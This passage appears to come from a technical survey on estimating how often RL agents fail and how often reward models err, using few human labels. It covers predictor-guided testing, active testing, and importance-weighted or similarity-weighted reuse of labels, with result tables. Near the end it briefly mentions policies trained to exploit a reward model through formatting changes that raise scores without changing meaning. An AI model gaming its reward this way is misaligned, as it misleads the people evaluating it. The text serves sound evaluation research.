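The table shows the number of episodes needed to find a failure and to estimate the failure rate. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The target for the rate was an estimate within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time.

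| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The median saving in finding a failure was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The savings in estimating the failure rate were much smaller, at 14-fold and 34-fold. One dangerous pose is enough to show that the agent can fall, but an estimate of the failure rate has to account for every dangerous pose.

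Rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training often found a new failure sooner than random testing, but for one humanoid agent it found none. The agent had learned to handle those starting poses but still fell from others. A list of known reward errors could mislead engineers in the same way after they retrain a reward model on it.

The method depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the predictor assigns a very low risk to a dangerous start, the test will rarely include it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues reduced this problem on the humanoid task by using a predictor that assigns higher risks to unfamiliar starts. They also suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

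The rate of reward errors would be harder to estimate this way because a person has to judge whether each reward is wrong, whereas the simulator detected crashes and falls automatically. The distribution of starting conditions also stayed fixed, while a policy's behaviour changes during training.

Related methods work on language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated how often models gave harmful responses to particular prompts. For most prompts, 1,000 samples with importance weights gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples.

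### Choosing which cases in a pool to label

Often engineers have a fixed pool of N unlabelled cases and can afford labels for only M of them. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose the cases one at a time, at random but with higher probabilities for those on which they expect the model to do badly. If q is the probability of the case picked at step m, its loss gets the weight

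v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

For a reward model, the loss could be 1 when its output differs from human judgment and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of the weighted losses.

If every remaining case is equally likely to be picked, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. With N = 10,000 and M = 100, the first case picked has a weight of 0.11 if its probability was ten times that value, and 9.9 if it was a tenth of it. If people label the whole pool, every weight becomes 1. The formula comes from earlier work by Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth. The estimate is unbiased as long as every remaining case has some chance of selection. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability to keep the weights from growing too large.

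If the losses were known beforehand, sampling in proportion to them would give the exact answer from a single label. In practice, a second model, called a surrogate, has to predict them. To reach the same precision as random sampling on image-recognition tasks, this method needed about a quarter as many labels on simpler data sets and about half as many on a harder one. Leaving out the weights made the models look worse than they were.

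Using the tested model's own uncertainty to choose test cases was risky. For one image classifier trained on little data, it gave less precise estimates than random sampling, probably because the classifier's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. The best surrogate (the model used to choose test cases) for that classifier was a random forest, which is a completely different kind of model. This suggests that the surrogate for a reward model should also be a different kind of model. If the surrogate shares the reward model's errors, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased.

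A reward model learns little from training on questions that people answer inconsistently, but a test has to include them because they still contribute to the model's disagreement rate.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the method's computation enough to use it on language models. Their surrogate learned from a few labelled examples in its prompt and never needed retraining. On text classification, the typical estimation error was 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling. They also estimated the size of this error from a single run, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time.

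The method did poorly in one case because of wrong labels. The researchers checked the 45 film-review sentences with the highest losses and found that 75% were mislabelled. A good surrogate directs sampling towards cases where the model seems to be wrong, but in some of these the person was wrong. Engineers should therefore have someone recheck the disagreements that carry the most weight.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives up unbiasedness when estimating how well an AI judge's scores correlate with human ratings. The method draws 20 random subsets of the pool and measures the judge's agreement with other AI models on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to that on the whole pool. The average error was 18.7% lower than with one random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels. It works only if a subset that is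 typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people. Errors shared by all the models could break that assumption, and the human labels would not necessarily reveal this.

### Reusing labels when the model changes

Human labels are usually for an older model's responses. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether importance weights could make old responses stand in for new ones. They used 4,961 prompts and five policies, with GPT-5's judgments in place of human ones. With weighted old responses, they ranked only 47% of pairs of policies correctly, no better than guessing. They ranked 94% correctly when they instead generated new responses and scored them with an AI judge, after adjusting its scores to match a small set of GPT-5's labels.

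The weights had passed a common check called the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and falls when a few dominate. The researchers adjusted the weights until it exceeded 80% of the real sample size. But it is calculated only from responses in the sample, so it can be high even if the new policy's typical responses are missing.

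Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, replace the ratio of probabilities with similarity of meaning. Their method converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then weights the old, labelled responses so that together they resemble the new model's responses as closely as possible. The estimate is

average AI judgment of the new responses + weighted average of (human label − AI judgment) on the old ones.

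If AI judges give the new model a win rate of 70%, but underestimate the win rate of the most similar old responses by 10 points, the corrected estimate is 80%.

One experiment used RewardBench 2. Xiang and colleagues paired responses from different models and counted a win when the benchmark's label favoured the response being evaluated. They used labels for two Qwen models and one Llama model to estimate the win rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 0.843. They also estimated the win rate for a mixture of Claude's and people's responses, which was 0.870. There were 1,400 labels for the first estimate and 1,600 for the second. Five small language models judged the responses by majority vote. These are the average errors over ten repetitions:

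| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude and people |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights alone | 0.273 | 0.263 |
| AI judges, importance-weighted correction | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| AI judges, unweighted correction | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| OTROPE | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| One large AI judge, no correction | 0.159 | 0.164 |

OTROPE had the smallest average error, 0.088, but that is nearly nine percentage points, too much to separate two similar models. Its errors also varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.083. It did better on Chatbot Arena votes, where it used labels for one older model's responses to predict the win rates of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with average errors of 0.029 and 0.013.

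These experiments estimate how often a language model wins, but the same formula could estimate how often a reward model is wrong if each label recorded whether the reward model disagreed with people. This would still require assuming that the reward model makes similar errors on responses with similar meanings. That assumption is doubtful for responses from a policy trained to exploit the reward model, because a small change in formatting can raise the score without changing the meaning.

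Collecting a few new labels for each new policy is safer. Landesberg and Narayan compare these labels with the judge's adjusted scores and check whether the average difference is zero. In their experiment, the adjustment passed this check for ordinary variations of the original policy but failed for a policy designed to be unhelpful, whose responses the judge overrated by 0.31 on average. Errors can still cancel out to an average of zero, so they suggest also checking separate bands of scores, the highest of which matters most for a reward model.
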